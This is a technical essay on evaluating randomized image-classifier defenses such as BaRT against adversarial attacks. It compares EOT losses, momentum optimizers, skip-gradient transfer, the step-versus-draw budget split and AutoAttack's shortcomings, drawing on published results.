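| Objective | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Cross-entropy of mean softmax | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Linear loss on mean logits | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |

Most of the difference between the three objectives appears only in longer attacks. At 50 steps, they are within two points of one another, and standard EOT matches the mean-softmax loss. Between 200 and 800 steps, standard EOT gains less than two points, while the linear loss gains almost eight. An evaluator who ran only standard EOT might see its curve flatten and conclude that the attack had found nearly all the adversarial examples that exist.

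They then fixed the attack at 200 steps and varied the number of draws:

| Objective | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Cross-entropy of mean softmax | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| Linear loss on mean logits | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |

Using four times as many draws made the linear loss eight points more effective but didn't help standard EOT. The small rise for standard EOT doesn't mean that extra draws hurt it, because the attack's own randomness can move the result by about a point. Both tables include an attack with 200 steps and ten draws, and the two results for standard EOT differ by 1.1 points (73.4% and 74.5%). The reported confidence intervals of around ±0.5 don't cover this variation.

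The two-class illustration suggests why extra draws might not help. If a few draws that the attack has already won get nearly all the weight, adding many confidently correct draws barely changes the gradient. Extra draws do help against some random defenses, however. When Guesmi and Shafique raised the number of draws from 5 to 20 against their four-filter defense, accuracy under an EOT attack fell by 5.8 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 draws alone lowered accuracy by 6.3 points at 8/255. Their defense has far fewer sources of randomness than a sequence of 14 transformations, so 20 draws cover much more of it. If extra draws don't strengthen an attack, that is a reason to try another loss before concluding that the defense is robust.

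### Fixing the order of transformations

The defense normally picks a new sequence of transformation types for every draw. In an appendix, Sitawarin and colleagues report a variation in which all draws within one attack step share the same sequence, though each draw still gets its own strengths and on/off choices. For the tuned defense, sharing a sequence fixes which 14 of the 18 types are used and their order. It also saves time, because the attacker can transform all copies together as a batch.

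This change alone reduced accuracy under standard EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%, a larger effect than any change of loss in the tables above.

When each step uses only one sequence of transformations, its gradient is biased toward that sequence. Suppose there are two equally likely sequences, A and B, and a pixel's average gradient is +3 under A and −1 under B. The overall average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but a step that uses B will lower it. If the attacker used full gradients and drew a new sequence for every step, these errors would average out. They don't if the attacker uses only the gradients' signs, because the +1 and −1 steps cancel and the pixel's value doesn't change on average.

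Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower variance, which fell from 0.97 to 0.94. This drop matters more than its size suggests because both values are close to 1, the variance for coin tosses. If the signs were equally lopsided at every pixel, the share of draws with the more common sign would rise from about 59% to 62%.

The trouble with this explanation is that the lower figure covers only draws that share a sequence. It leaves out the differences between sequences, which return at the next step. Let W be the variance among draws with the same sequence and B the additional variance between sequences. The variance of the average gradient is then

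$$\frac{W+B}{n}\ \text{with a new sequence for every draw}, \qquad \frac{W}{n}+B\ \text{with one shared sequence.}$$

If the two measurements come from comparable images, W is about 0.94 and B is about 0.03. Sharing a sequence across ten draws then raises the variance around the defense's overall average from about 0.097 to 0.124. By that measure, sharing should have weakened the attack.

A more likely explanation is that sharing a sequence partly corrects the weights in standard EOT. Suppose the attack has fooled the network under sequence A, with a margin of −2, but the network is still confidently right under B, with a margin of 6. If one step mixes the two, the draws from A determine the sign of almost every pixel's update. If each step uses a single sequence, the steps that use B follow B's gradients, and taking signs makes those steps as large as A's. The attack then keeps making progress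 on sequences where it has not yet fooled the network. If this is right, a shared sequence should help the linear loss much less, since its weights are already equal. Sitawarin and colleagues did not report that comparison.

### How much of the gain belongs to the loss

According to the same appendix, every attack in the paper except the baseline used a shared sequence. The comparison between standard EOT and the other losses therefore changed both the loss and whether the sequence was shared.

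| Objective | New sequence for every draw | One shared sequence per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 71.7% (800 steps); 70.8% (steps not stated) | 51.4% (steps not stated) |
| Cross-entropy of mean softmax | Not reported | 65.1% (800 steps) |
| Linear loss on mean logits | Not reported | 58.3% (800 steps) |

In the right-hand column, accuracy is lowest under standard EOT, so it looks like the strongest of the three attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues don't give the number of steps for that result, so the attack may have run for longer than the others. But the numbers don't support their conclusion that the mean-softmax loss beats standard EOT, and the linear loss's 13-point advantage over standard EOT may come entirely from the shared sequence.

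The comparison between the linear and mean-softmax losses is fairer, since both used a shared sequence. The linear loss did better by 1.7 points at 50 steps, 4.9 at 200 and 6.8 at 800. There is also some evidence that the loss matters in the full attack. With the paper's best optimizer but without the linear loss, accuracy fell only to 23%. Adding the linear loss and changing how gradients pass through the network's skip connections lowered it to 6%. Both attacks used a shared sequence, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the skip-connection change.

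To settle the question, an evaluator could complete the table by running each loss with and without a shared sequence, using the same number of steps and draws for all six attacks. Two of these attacks, standard EOT with a shared sequence and the linear loss without one, would provide most of the missing information.

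## Choosing the optimizer and the number of steps

Each step of plain PGD uses only the signs of the latest gradient. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, ten such steps usually bring an ordinary network's accuracy close to the lowest any known attack reaches. Against their tuned defense, even their best attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, and it lowered accuracy that far only because its steps also used earlier gradients.

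### Why plain PGD wanders

Take one colour value that the attacker should raise, and suppose that the noisy gradient has the right sign on 55% of steps. After 100 steps, the value has gone up about 55 times and down about 45 times, a net drift of 10 steps. The random variation around that drift is also about 10 steps, so roughly one such value in six ends up lower than it started. After 1,000 steps the drift is 100 steps and the noise only about 31, and fewer than one value in 1,000 ends up on the wrong side. In general, if the sign is right with probability p, then after T steps

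$$\text{drift} = (2p-1)\,T, \qquad \text{noise} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)\,T}.$$

The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps T and the noise only in proportion to √T, so a long attack can succeed where a short one fails.

This calculation ignores the perturbation budget, which limits how far the value can drift. With a budget of 16/255 and steps of 4/255, the original value is only four steps from the edge of the allowed range, and once the value reaches the correct edge, each wrong sign moves it back. Its average position settles at only about 32% of the way from the original value to that edge, however many steps the attacker takes. With steps a tenth as large, the average is about 89% of the way, but getting there takes about 400 steps. Plain PGD therefore needs small steps as well as many of them. The comparison of gradient sources on the rebuilt BaRT used 40 steps of 4/255 at this budget,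 so a longer attack with smaller steps might have pushed accuracy below the reported 25%.

More steps help only if the estimated gradient's sign is right more than half the time. *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (Safaryan and Richtárik, 2019) proves that under this condition, following signs converges on smooth functions even if the gradients are biased. Convergence here means that the gradient shrinks, which doesn't guarantee the best possible solution. The paper also describes a two-variable problem where the condition fails. The minimum is at (0, 0), but from any point where the two variables add up to 2, every step raises one variable and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum always stays at 2. A colour value can get stuck in a similar way if most draws have the opposite sign to the average gradient. The attacker then needs more draws per step, because more steps won't correct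 the error.

### Momentum

Momentum makes the attack remember. The attacker keeps a velocity v for every colour value and updates it at each step with the new gradient sign Ĝ:

$$v \leftarrow \mu v + \hat G, \qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}} \leftarrow x_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha v.$$

The damping constant μ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old gradients fade. At μ = 0, the attack is plain PGD. If the gradient's sign never changes, the velocity builds up to 1/(1−μ), which is 10 for μ = 0.9 and 100 for μ = 0.99. If the sign keeps flipping, the contributions mostly cancel.

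For the value whose gradient sign is right 55% of the time, the velocity eventually has the right sign about 67% of the time with μ = 0.9 and about 92% with μ = 0.99. Because the budget limits how far the value can move, a velocity that is right 92% of the time holds it at the correct edge of the budget for most of the run, while plain PGD moves it off that edge on 45% of steps. Without a budget, momentum would gain the attacker little, because over a long run it multiplies the drift and the noise by the same factor, as a larger step would.

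The drawback of a long memory is that the best direction for a pixel can change during the attack, while a velocity built up over hundreds of steps keeps pushing it in the old direction. Lucas, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Momentum*, describe this as a trade-off between speed and stability, since a large μ speeds up progress in directions where the gradient is small but consistent and causes oscillation where the loss curves sharply.

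Sitawarin and colleagues tried common optimizers, including Adam and stochastic gradient descent with ordinary or Nesterov momentum. Higher momentum made the attack faster and stronger, but the results were very sensitive to the momentum constant, and the best value changed with the dataset and the transformations. An evaluator who picks the wrong constant gets a weak attack and may conclude that the defense is stronger than it is.

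Aggregated momentum (AggMo), the method that Lucas, Sun and colleagues proposed for training networks, avoids choosing one constant. It keeps several velocities with different damping and moves along their average:

$$v_b \leftarrow \mu_b v_b + \hat G \ \ \text{for } b = 1,\dots,B, \qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}} \leftarrow x_{\mathrm{adv}} + \frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b.$$

AggMo's constants follow the rule μ_b = 1 − 0.1^(b−1), which gives 0, 0.9 and 0.99 for the default three velocities. Suppose the gradient signs for one colour value are +1, +1 and −1. On the third iteration, plain PGD lowers the value by a full step. AggMo's velocities are then −1, 0.71 and 0.97, which average 0.23, so it still raises the value slightly. If the minus signs continued, the velocities with smaller constants would reverse first and offset the others. AggMo adds little computation, because the velocities take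 only a few additions and multiplications, while the gradient takes a full pass through the transformations and the network.

Sitawarin and colleagues used six velocities. A wide range of values of B beat ordinary momentum with a fine-tuned constant, and results stopped improving at B = 4. If they followed the same rule for the constants, the fourth is 0.999, which already gives a memory of around 1,000 steps. The fifth and sixth velocities would barely fade over an attack of that length, so they would add little, which would explain why results stopped improving.

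### The full attack

The attack combines AggMo, the linear loss, the shared sequence of transformations, and a change to the network's backward pass that the next part explains. It takes an image x with label y, the budget ε, the number of steps T, the number of draws n, the step sizes α and the damping constants μ.

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every colour value of x, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is the starting point x_adv.
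2. Set all B velocities to zero.
3. Draw n random settings of the defense, with the same sequence of transformation types in each.
4. Transform x_adv with each draw, run the network on the results, average the logits and compute the linear loss.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to x_adv, reducing the part that passes through the network's residual modules.
6. Keep only the signs of the gradient.
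7. Multiply each velocity by its damping constant and add the signs.
8. Move x_adv by α times the average velocity.
9. Return any colour value that has left the budget, or the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value.
10. Repeat lines 3 to 9 until T steps are complete, then return x_adv.

Sitawarin and colleagues' workshop and conference papers both omit line 9 of the algorithm. A reimplementation of the attack has to include it, because velocities can grow far larger than 1 and would otherwise push the image outside the perturbation budget.

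Taking signs in line 6, before the velocities accumulate, prevents a few steps with unusually large gradients from outweighing hundreds of others. Sitawarin and colleagues report that using signs made their attacks much stronger.

### Transferring to unseen draws

Each random draw turns the network into a slightly different classifier, so Sitawarin and colleagues also describe the defense as an ensemble with practically unlimited members. The attacker optimizes the perturbation on some members, and the defense then classifies the image with others. Even a white-box attack is therefore partly a black-box attack, since the perturbation must transfer to members the attacker never sampled.

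Attackers had long studied transfer in another setting, where they make adversarial examples on one network to fool a second one whose weights they don't know. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), Dong, Liao and colleagues attacked several networks at once and found that averaging logits worked better than averaging probabilities or losses. Sitawarin and colleagues borrowed four techniques from this literature:

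- Momentum boosting, from Dong and colleagues, accumulates gradients over the steps and takes the sign of the total. On ImageNet, it raised the share of Inception-v3 examples that also fooled Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%.
- Linear backpropagation, which Guo, Li and Chen (2020) introduced in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, runs the network normally but computes the gradient as if some of its nonlinear activations were absent.
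- The skip-gradient method weakens the gradient that comes through the network's residual modules.
- A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label instead of any error.

The skip-gradient method comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block adds a correction to its input, so z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i). The input passes along the skip connection unchanged, while the residual module f computes the correction. The gradient through L blocks is a product with one factor per block, and the method multiplies the residual part of each factor by a constant γ:

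$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_L}\ \prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

At γ = 1 this is the true gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues used γ = 0.5. For three blocks, the product expands into eight terms, one for each route back to the image. With γ = 0.5, the route that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight, while the route through all three residual modules keeps an eighth.

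According to Wu and colleagues, the examples transfer better because of low-level features, which skip connections preserve. When they made the examples on a ResNet-34, the method raised the share that fooled Inception-v3 from 24.4% to 43.4%. Sitawarin and colleagues also used a ResNet-34 for the model they defended on Imagenette.

The four techniques were less effective against the tuned defense. The table gives accuracy under attack without AggMo, and lower figures mean a stronger attack. The first three columns vary the number of steps with ten draws each, and the last three vary the number of draws with 200 steps.

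| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear loss alone | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |
| With momentum boosting | 78.5% | 72.7% | 65.3% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 71.1% |
| With linear backpropagation | 82.9% | 70.6% | 65.2% | 75.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| With the skip-gradient method | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% | 66.9% | 62.6% | 59.6% |
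| With a targeted attack | 80.8% | 68.7% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Only the skip-gradient method helped at all six settings, though its gain grew from an amount too small to distinguish from noise at 50 steps to almost seven points at 800. An evaluator who compared the techniques at 50 steps would have made the wrong choice for a long attack, picking momentum boosting and probably dropping the skip-gradient method.

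Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the method's success to lower variance, because it made gradients from different draws agree more. In the formula, the 1 in each factor is the same for every draw, while the residual term depends on the transformed image, so shrinking that term should remove some of the disagreement. But lower variance can't be the whole explanation, because linear backpropagation should have reduced it too, since which activations block the gradient also depends on the transformed image, and yet it weakened the attack at every setting. Perhaps the distortion it adds to the gradient outweighs the benefit of lower variance. A distorted gradient does more harm to an attacker who knows the network's weights than to one attacking a network whose weights are unknown.

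The targeted attack did slightly worse throughout. With ten classes, being able to use whichever wrong label is easiest may help an attack more than having a fixed goal.

The failure of momentum boosting looks odd, given how much momentum contributed to the full attack. The order of operations may explain it. Momentum boosting adds up the gradients and then takes the sign, so a colour value moves by a full step even if the gradients so far are almost evenly split. AggMo takes the sign of each gradient before adding, so an even split produces hardly any movement. Alternatively, the damping constant may have been badly chosen. Sitawarin and colleagues don't report its value for this test.

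### Results on Imagenette

The tuned defense classified 89.0% of clean images correctly. The EOT baseline reduced this to 70.8% and the full attack to 6.3%, both at a budget of 16/255. An evaluator who ran only the baseline would have concluded that the defense lost about a fifth of its accuracy under attack, when it could lose more than nine-tenths.

Sitawarin and colleagues summarize this as a "4.3×" improvement, which is a ratio of drops in accuracy, not of speeds. They give the drops as 83 and 19 points. With the unrounded figures, the drops are 82.7 and 18.3 points and the ratio is about 4.5. The ratio of the remaining accuracies, 70.8% and 6.3%, is 11.

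They also ran the attack with some of its parts removed:

| Attack | Linear loss and skip gradients | AggMo | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT baseline | No | No | 70.8% |
| Without momentum | Yes | No | 51% |
| AggMo only | No | Yes | 23% |
| Full attack | Yes | Yes | 6.3% |

The optimizer made the largest difference. Adding AggMo to the linear loss and skip gradients lowered accuracy by 45 points, a fair comparison because both attacks used a shared sequence of transformations. Adding the linear loss and skip gradients to AggMo lowered accuracy by 17 points and made the attack converge much faster.

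Sharing a sequence was enough on its own to bring standard EOT down to about the 51% in the second row, so the top row is not a fair baseline. The linear loss and skip gradients may therefore have added nothing without AggMo, which casts doubt on the paper's claim that all three techniques "play important roles". The evidence for AggMo is strong, but the evidence for the other two rests mainly on the 17-point difference.

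### How long to run the attack

In their conference slides, Sitawarin and colleagues advise using at least a few thousand steps, with momentum where possible. Many evaluations use far fewer. Guesmi and Shafique tested their four-filter defense in 2025 with an adaptive attack of 40 steps and five draws per step. On the tuned Imagenette defense, every attack in the table of transfer techniques left accuracy near 80% after 50 steps. Forty steps may have been closer to enough against only four filters, but a longer run would be needed to show that.

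A flat curve is not enough evidence either. On their poster, Sitawarin and colleagues say the existing attack needs thousands of steps and still doesn't converge to good solutions. Plain PGD can level off because its steps are too large for the noise, as with the colour value that settled a third of the way to the edge. Before treating a plateau as the defense's real accuracy, an evaluator should try a smaller step size and at least one optimizer with momentum.

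### Why CIFAR-10 changed so little

Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a separate defense for CIFAR-10 and attacked it at a budget of 8/255.

| | Clean | EOT baseline | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (16/255) | 89.0% | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 81.1% | 33.8% | 29.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the full attack gained only four points over the baseline. That is an improvement of about 1.1 times, compared with 4.3 times on Imagenette by the same measure.

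One plausible reason is that the CIFAR-10 gradients were less noisy, so plain PGD had already found most of the adversarial examples. An Imagenette image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. A crop or rotation can move a detail by a hundred pixels in an Imagenette image but only by a few in a CIFAR-10 image, so the gradient at a given pixel probably changes less from draw to draw on CIFAR-10. The researchers published no variance measurements for CIFAR-10 to confirm this.

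The smaller budget may matter too. At 16/255, successful perturbations evidently exist for nearly every Imagenette image, and the difficulty is finding them through the noise. Many CIFAR-10 images may have no such perturbation at 8/255. If so, a better optimizer would help little, and much of the 29.9% is real robustness.

Another explanation, less favourable to the defense, is that the attack was poorly suited to CIFAR-10. The published comparisons of losses, transfer techniques and optimizers all used Imagenette, and the best momentum constant varied between datasets. AggMo reduces sensitivity to this constant but may not remove it. Repeating the optimizer comparison on CIFAR-10, with several step sizes and a few thousand steps, would show whether the 29.9% can fall further.

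## Dividing the computing budget between steps and random samples

An attacker who can compute 1,000 gradients could take 1,000 steps with one random draw each, or 100 steps with ten draws each. Taking k steps with m draws per step requires k × m gradient computations. (Here k is the number of attack steps, not the number of BaRT's transformations.) Since 2018, evaluators have mostly assumed that attacking a random defense requires EOT, and therefore many draws per step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by setting m to 1.

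The product k × m measures total work, but running time also depends on how much of that work can be done in parallel. The k steps have to run one after another, while the m draws within each step can run at the same time. If a graphics card has room for m transformed copies of every image in the batch, a step with m draws takes about as long as a step with one. If the images already fill the card, the step takes m times as long.

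### Breaking defenses without EOT

Gao and colleagues started with a defense that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, ten steps with five draws each fooled the network every time, and so did 50 steps with one draw each. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label, both attacks succeeded on 99.0% of images. EOT was unnecessary here, but both attacks succeeded too often for the test to show which split is better.

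They then reran five published EOT attacks with one random sample per step, changing only the number of steps and the step size. An attack succeeds if it fools the defense on an image that the defense classified correctly before the attack.

| Defense | EOT attack (k × m) | Success | One-draw attack (k) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
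| Random pruning of the network's activations | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation function | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector that adds noise to the image | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Only the top two defenses in the table use random transformations. The discontinuous activation function is deterministic, and its attackers added noise to the image to smooth a jagged loss. The table understates how much computation that attack used. According to the appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, m rose from 100 to 1,000 at the 20th step and to 20,000 at the 40th. If the attack ran for all 100 steps, it used about 1.2 million gradients, some 30 times as many as the one-draw version.

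Gao and colleagues concluded that most random defenses have too little randomness to stop even an ordinary attack. In a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), they added that the attack needs more steps and a smaller step size. Their own results are more mixed, since they cut the step size a hundredfold against random cropping but kept the original step size and added no steps against resizing and pruning.

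### Why one draw per step can be enough

Their explanation is that an iterative attack already contains an "implicit expectation across iterations". Each step uses a fresh random draw, and the final perturbation accumulates the effects of many steps, so the attack averages across steps, while EOT averages over several draws within each step. This requires fresh draws, whereas Xie and colleagues used 21 fixed patterns to attack their own resizing defense. An attack that draws one new pattern per step can use up to 200 different patterns in 200 steps.

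The bound from Ghadimi and Lan shows how the two kinds of averaging compare. Averaging m independent draws divides the gradient's standard deviation σ by √m, so after k steps the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] \le \frac{cD^2}{k} + \frac{2D\sigma}{\sqrt{km}}.$$

The noise term depends only on the product km, so how the attacker splits the budget doesn't affect it. The other term shrinks only with more steps. Under this bound, one draw per step is therefore the best use of a fixed number of gradients, as long as the attacker also picks the best step size.

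That condition matters a lot in practice. For example, if a colour value has a perturbation budget of 8/255 and its gradient has the right sign on 55% of draws, averaging ten draws raises this to about 65%, assuming the noise is bell-shaped. As before, wrong signs keep the value, on average, short of the correct edge of the budget.

| Draws per step | Step size | Average position, as a share of the way to the correct edge | Gradients needed to reach the edge at average speed |
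|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/255 | 32% | 40 |
| 1 | 0.5/255 | 72% | 160 |
| 10 | 2/255 | 73% | 130 |
| 1 | 0.125/255 | 93% | 640 |
| 10 | 0.5/255 | 93% | 520 |

For a similar number of gradients, taking one draw per step with a small step size gives about the same result as taking ten draws with a step size four times as large. But at the same step size, one draw looks much worse. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, PGD with one draw likewise did best with small steps, while EOT needed larger ones. Against the discontinuous activation function, the two attacks made almost identical progress per gradient once each had a suitable step size.

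Averaging over time probably doesn't explain the result for random resizing. The step size was 0.1, while the allowed range for each colour value is 16/255 wide, or about 0.063. In standard PGD, a step that large overwrites everything the earlier steps did. If the attack ran that way, a gradient from one draw must have worked on most other draws, which would mean the defense had very little useful randomness to average over.

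### When extra draws help

Gao and colleagues tested when EOT starts to matter by attacking defenses with different amounts of randomness, using up to 1,000 steps, up to 20 draws per step and four step sizes. One defense was BaRT's noise group alone, which adds one of six kinds of noise at a random strength. Targeted attacks on this defense succeeded on nearly every image, both with ten steps of ten draws and with 100 steps of one draw.

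The other was randomized smoothing on ImageNet. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, one draw per step still worked well if the attack ran for more steps. At 0.5, which is about 16 times the perturbation budget, EOT did better than one draw per step whenever both attacks used the same number of gradients. A targeted attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while one with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%.

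This contradicts the bound, in which one draw per step is never worse. It may be because PGD keeps only the signs of gradients, and extra steps can't correct a sign that is wrong on most draws. The smallest step size they tried, 0.5/255, may also have been too large for such noisy gradients, in which case part of the 5.5-point gap comes from the choice of step sizes. Gao and colleagues also point out that targeted attacks benefit more from precise gradients, so the gap might be smaller for an attacker who accepts any wrong label.

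Another reason to use several draws is that the attacker can average their logits or probabilities before computing the loss. This averaging has no effect with a single draw, so an attacker who sets m to 1 gives up the losses that worked best against the tuned Imagenette defense.

### Unnecessary in one study, too weak in another

Gao and colleagues found EOT mostly unnecessary. In the same year, Sitawarin and colleagues found it far too weak, as it left their tuned defense with 70.8% accuracy. The results are compatible because the defenses differed greatly in how random they were. A random rotation uses one random number, while the tuned defense draws a sequence of 14 transformations.

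Another experiment by Gao and colleagues supports this explanation. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations in random order on Imagenette, using the same ResNet-34 architecture as Sitawarin and colleagues but half the perturbation budget. Even after the network was trained on transformed images, an attack of 200 steps with one random draw per step succeeded on nearly every image. Gao and colleagues expected the limitations they found on this subset of transformations to hold for all of BaRT. That seems doubtful for the claim about EOT, because the gradients are noisiest for longer sequences.

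The optimizers differed too. Gao and colleagues deliberately left out momentum, while the attack that broke the tuned defense used AggMo, which in effect improves on the averaging that one-draw PGD does implicitly.

The results on the tuned defense also fit the idea that steps and draws are roughly interchangeable. With the linear loss, starting from 200 steps and ten draws, each doubling of either the steps or the draws improved the attack by about four points. With the skip-gradient method, doubling the steps improved it by about six points, and doubling the draws by only three. In both cases, using extra gradient computations for more steps worked at least as well as using them for more draws.

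### Three recent cases

Guesmi and Shafique's evaluation of the four-filter defense *DRIFT* stopped too early. Their main EOT results used five random draws per step and only 200 gradients per image. On a vision transformer with a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 57.6% with five draws, 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with 20. They describe "partial saturation" at low perturbation budgets, which is fair at 1/255, where going from ten draws to 20 lowered accuracy by only one point. At 4/255, the same increase lowered accuracy by almost six points, so it had not levelled off, and the main results overstate it by at least 19 points.

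Random sampling was also an inefficient way to attack this defense. If each draw picks one of the four filters at random, the chance of missing at least one filter is 77% with five draws and 22% with ten. Running all four filters at every step would require computing only four gradients per step, and the evaluator would then only need to find how many steps the attack needs.

Diffusion-based defenses are harder because nobody can list all the random draws they could make. Liu and Wei argue that EOT against such a defense is a transfer attack, because the defense classifies the image using a single draw that the attacker has never seen. In their CIFAR-10 test, perturbations made under one fixed draw of the noise and tested under another left 77.4% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for ordinary PGD and 59.3% for PGD with EOT.

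This order is expected if optimizing a perturbation over more draws makes it transfer better. It doesn't show that EOT beats a longer one-draw attack, because EOT presumably used more gradients. Liu and Wei predict that an attack with many more draws would lower accuracy further, but they didn't test one, so nobody knows how far accuracy would fall below 59.3% before leveling off. It could level off well above the 23.7% they measured for an attacker who knows the noise in advance.

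A larger budget can't make up for poor gradients either. Gao and colleagues thought DiffPure, the best-known defense of this kind, might have survived its original tests because they used too few steps and draws (100 steps with 20 to 30 draws). Liu and Wei recount that a later evaluation cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 46.8%. That evaluation relied on the full gradient through the diffusion model, so the budget was not the only problem and may not have been the main one.

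In the third case, EOT did worse than plain PGD. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes ROSS, a detector for images unlike those a network was trained on. ROSS adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 25 copies of an image, scores each copy, and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. The EOT attack targeted the whole detector, with five draws and a budget of 4/255, while plain PGD targeted the score of the image without noise. The detector's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks normal images above unusual ones, was about three points higher under the EOT attack.

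Stoica and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that EOT has no advantage unless the noise reaches 0.5. Gao and colleagues' experiments support a narrower claim, because they tested smoothing on ImageNet at only two noise levels, 0.25 and 0.5, and on a classifier rather than a detector. The comparison on ROSS also changed both the use of EOT and the score under attack. A median passes its gradient back only through the middle score, so if the attack differentiated the median directly, most of its five draws contributed little. A fairer test would average the gradient of the basic score over noisy copies and compare that with plain PGD at the same k × m.

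### Choosing k and m

Evaluations often copy their number of draws from earlier work. Hill and colleagues noted in 2020 that 10 to 30 was typical, and that researchers often used the same number to decide whether an attack had succeeded. These choices should be separate. The right m depends on how noisy the gradients are, while the number of draws used to judge success depends on how stable the defense's label is. An evaluator can choose the split as follows:

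1. Fix the loss, the optimizer and the success criterion, and set aside a few hundred images for tuning the attack.
2. If the defense has only a handful of possible draws, use all of them at every step. Otherwise, find the largest m that fits on the graphics card without slowing each step much.
3. Compare several splits of the same k × m, including m = 1. Try several step sizes for each split, and if the best one is the smallest or largest in the range, extend the range.
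4. Starting from the best split, double k while keeping m fixed, then double m while keeping k fixed. Tune the step size again each time.
5. Keep whichever doubling lowered accuracy more, and repeat until neither lowers it by more than the attack's own random variation.
6. Run the final attack on the full test set, and publish both curves along with k, m and the step size.

The fourth step needs both doublings because more random samples won't help if the attack takes too few steps to move the image far enough, and more attack steps won't always make up for noisy gradients.

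The evaluator has to repeat the whole attack with new draws to measure the random variation in the fifth step. Results from standard EOT on the tuned Imagenette defense varied by about a point between runs with the same settings, so a one-point gain from a single doubling could be chance. Quadrupling k or m makes a slow decline easier to see.

Even two flat curves show only that this attack has stopped improving. Standard EOT would almost have passed this test on the tuned defense while accuracy was still above 70%.

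## Telling a failed attack from a robust defense

When an attack stops improving, either few adversarial examples remain or the attack can't find the ones that do. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so evaluators need to check the attack separately. Many evaluations skip these checks and rely on AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks, but it did worse than ordinary EOT against the tuned Imagenette defense.

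### Why AutoAttack misleads on random defenses

Two of AutoAttack's attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-T, are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. APGD-CE raises the cross-entropy loss, and APGD-T pushes the image toward chosen wrong labels. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square uses no gradients, but makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. To save time, AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image as soon as the classifier misclassifies it, and saves the perturbation from that moment.

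Counting an image as broken after one misclassification makes sense for a deterministic classifier, which will get the same image wrong again. But a random defense may have made the error only by chance, which becomes likely when an attack checks the label after every step. AutoAttack would then count the image as broken and save a useless perturbation.

Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect on their Imagenette defense, which has 89.0% clean accuracy. They ran AutoAttack in its standard mode, with ten EOT draws added, and in its "random" mode, which uses only two versions of APGD with 20 draws per step. The table compares the share of images the defense never got wrong during the attack with its average accuracy on the saved images.

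| Attack | Never misclassified during the attack | Average accuracy on saved images |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, random mode | 83.8% | 88.6% |
| AutoAttack, standard mode | 77.3% | 85.5% |
| EOT baseline | – | 70.8% |
| Full attack | – | 6.3% |

In standard mode, AutoAttack seemed to lower accuracy by 11.7 points, but only 3.6 points of that loss remained on the saved images. In random mode, the apparent loss shrank from 5.2 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. An evaluator who followed the recommendation in AutoAttack to use random mode would have concluded that the defense was almost perfectly robust. On CIFAR-10, standard mode left accuracy at 61.1%, while the EOT baseline left it at 33.8%.

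Early stopping can't be the only problem, because even with every chance error counted against the defense, its accuracy was 77.3%, still higher than the baseline's 70.8%. In standard mode, accuracy was 82.0% after APGD-CE, 78.8% after APGD-T, 78.0% after FAB and 77.3% after Square, so FAB and Square added little. AutoAttack's gradient attacks take only 100 steps by default, and attacks on this defense needed more than 1,000.

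Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) point out in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that when AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints an "easy-to-miss warning" suggesting the random mode. That mode leaves out Square, the suite's only gradient-free attack, so an evaluation in that mode has no protection against gradient masking.

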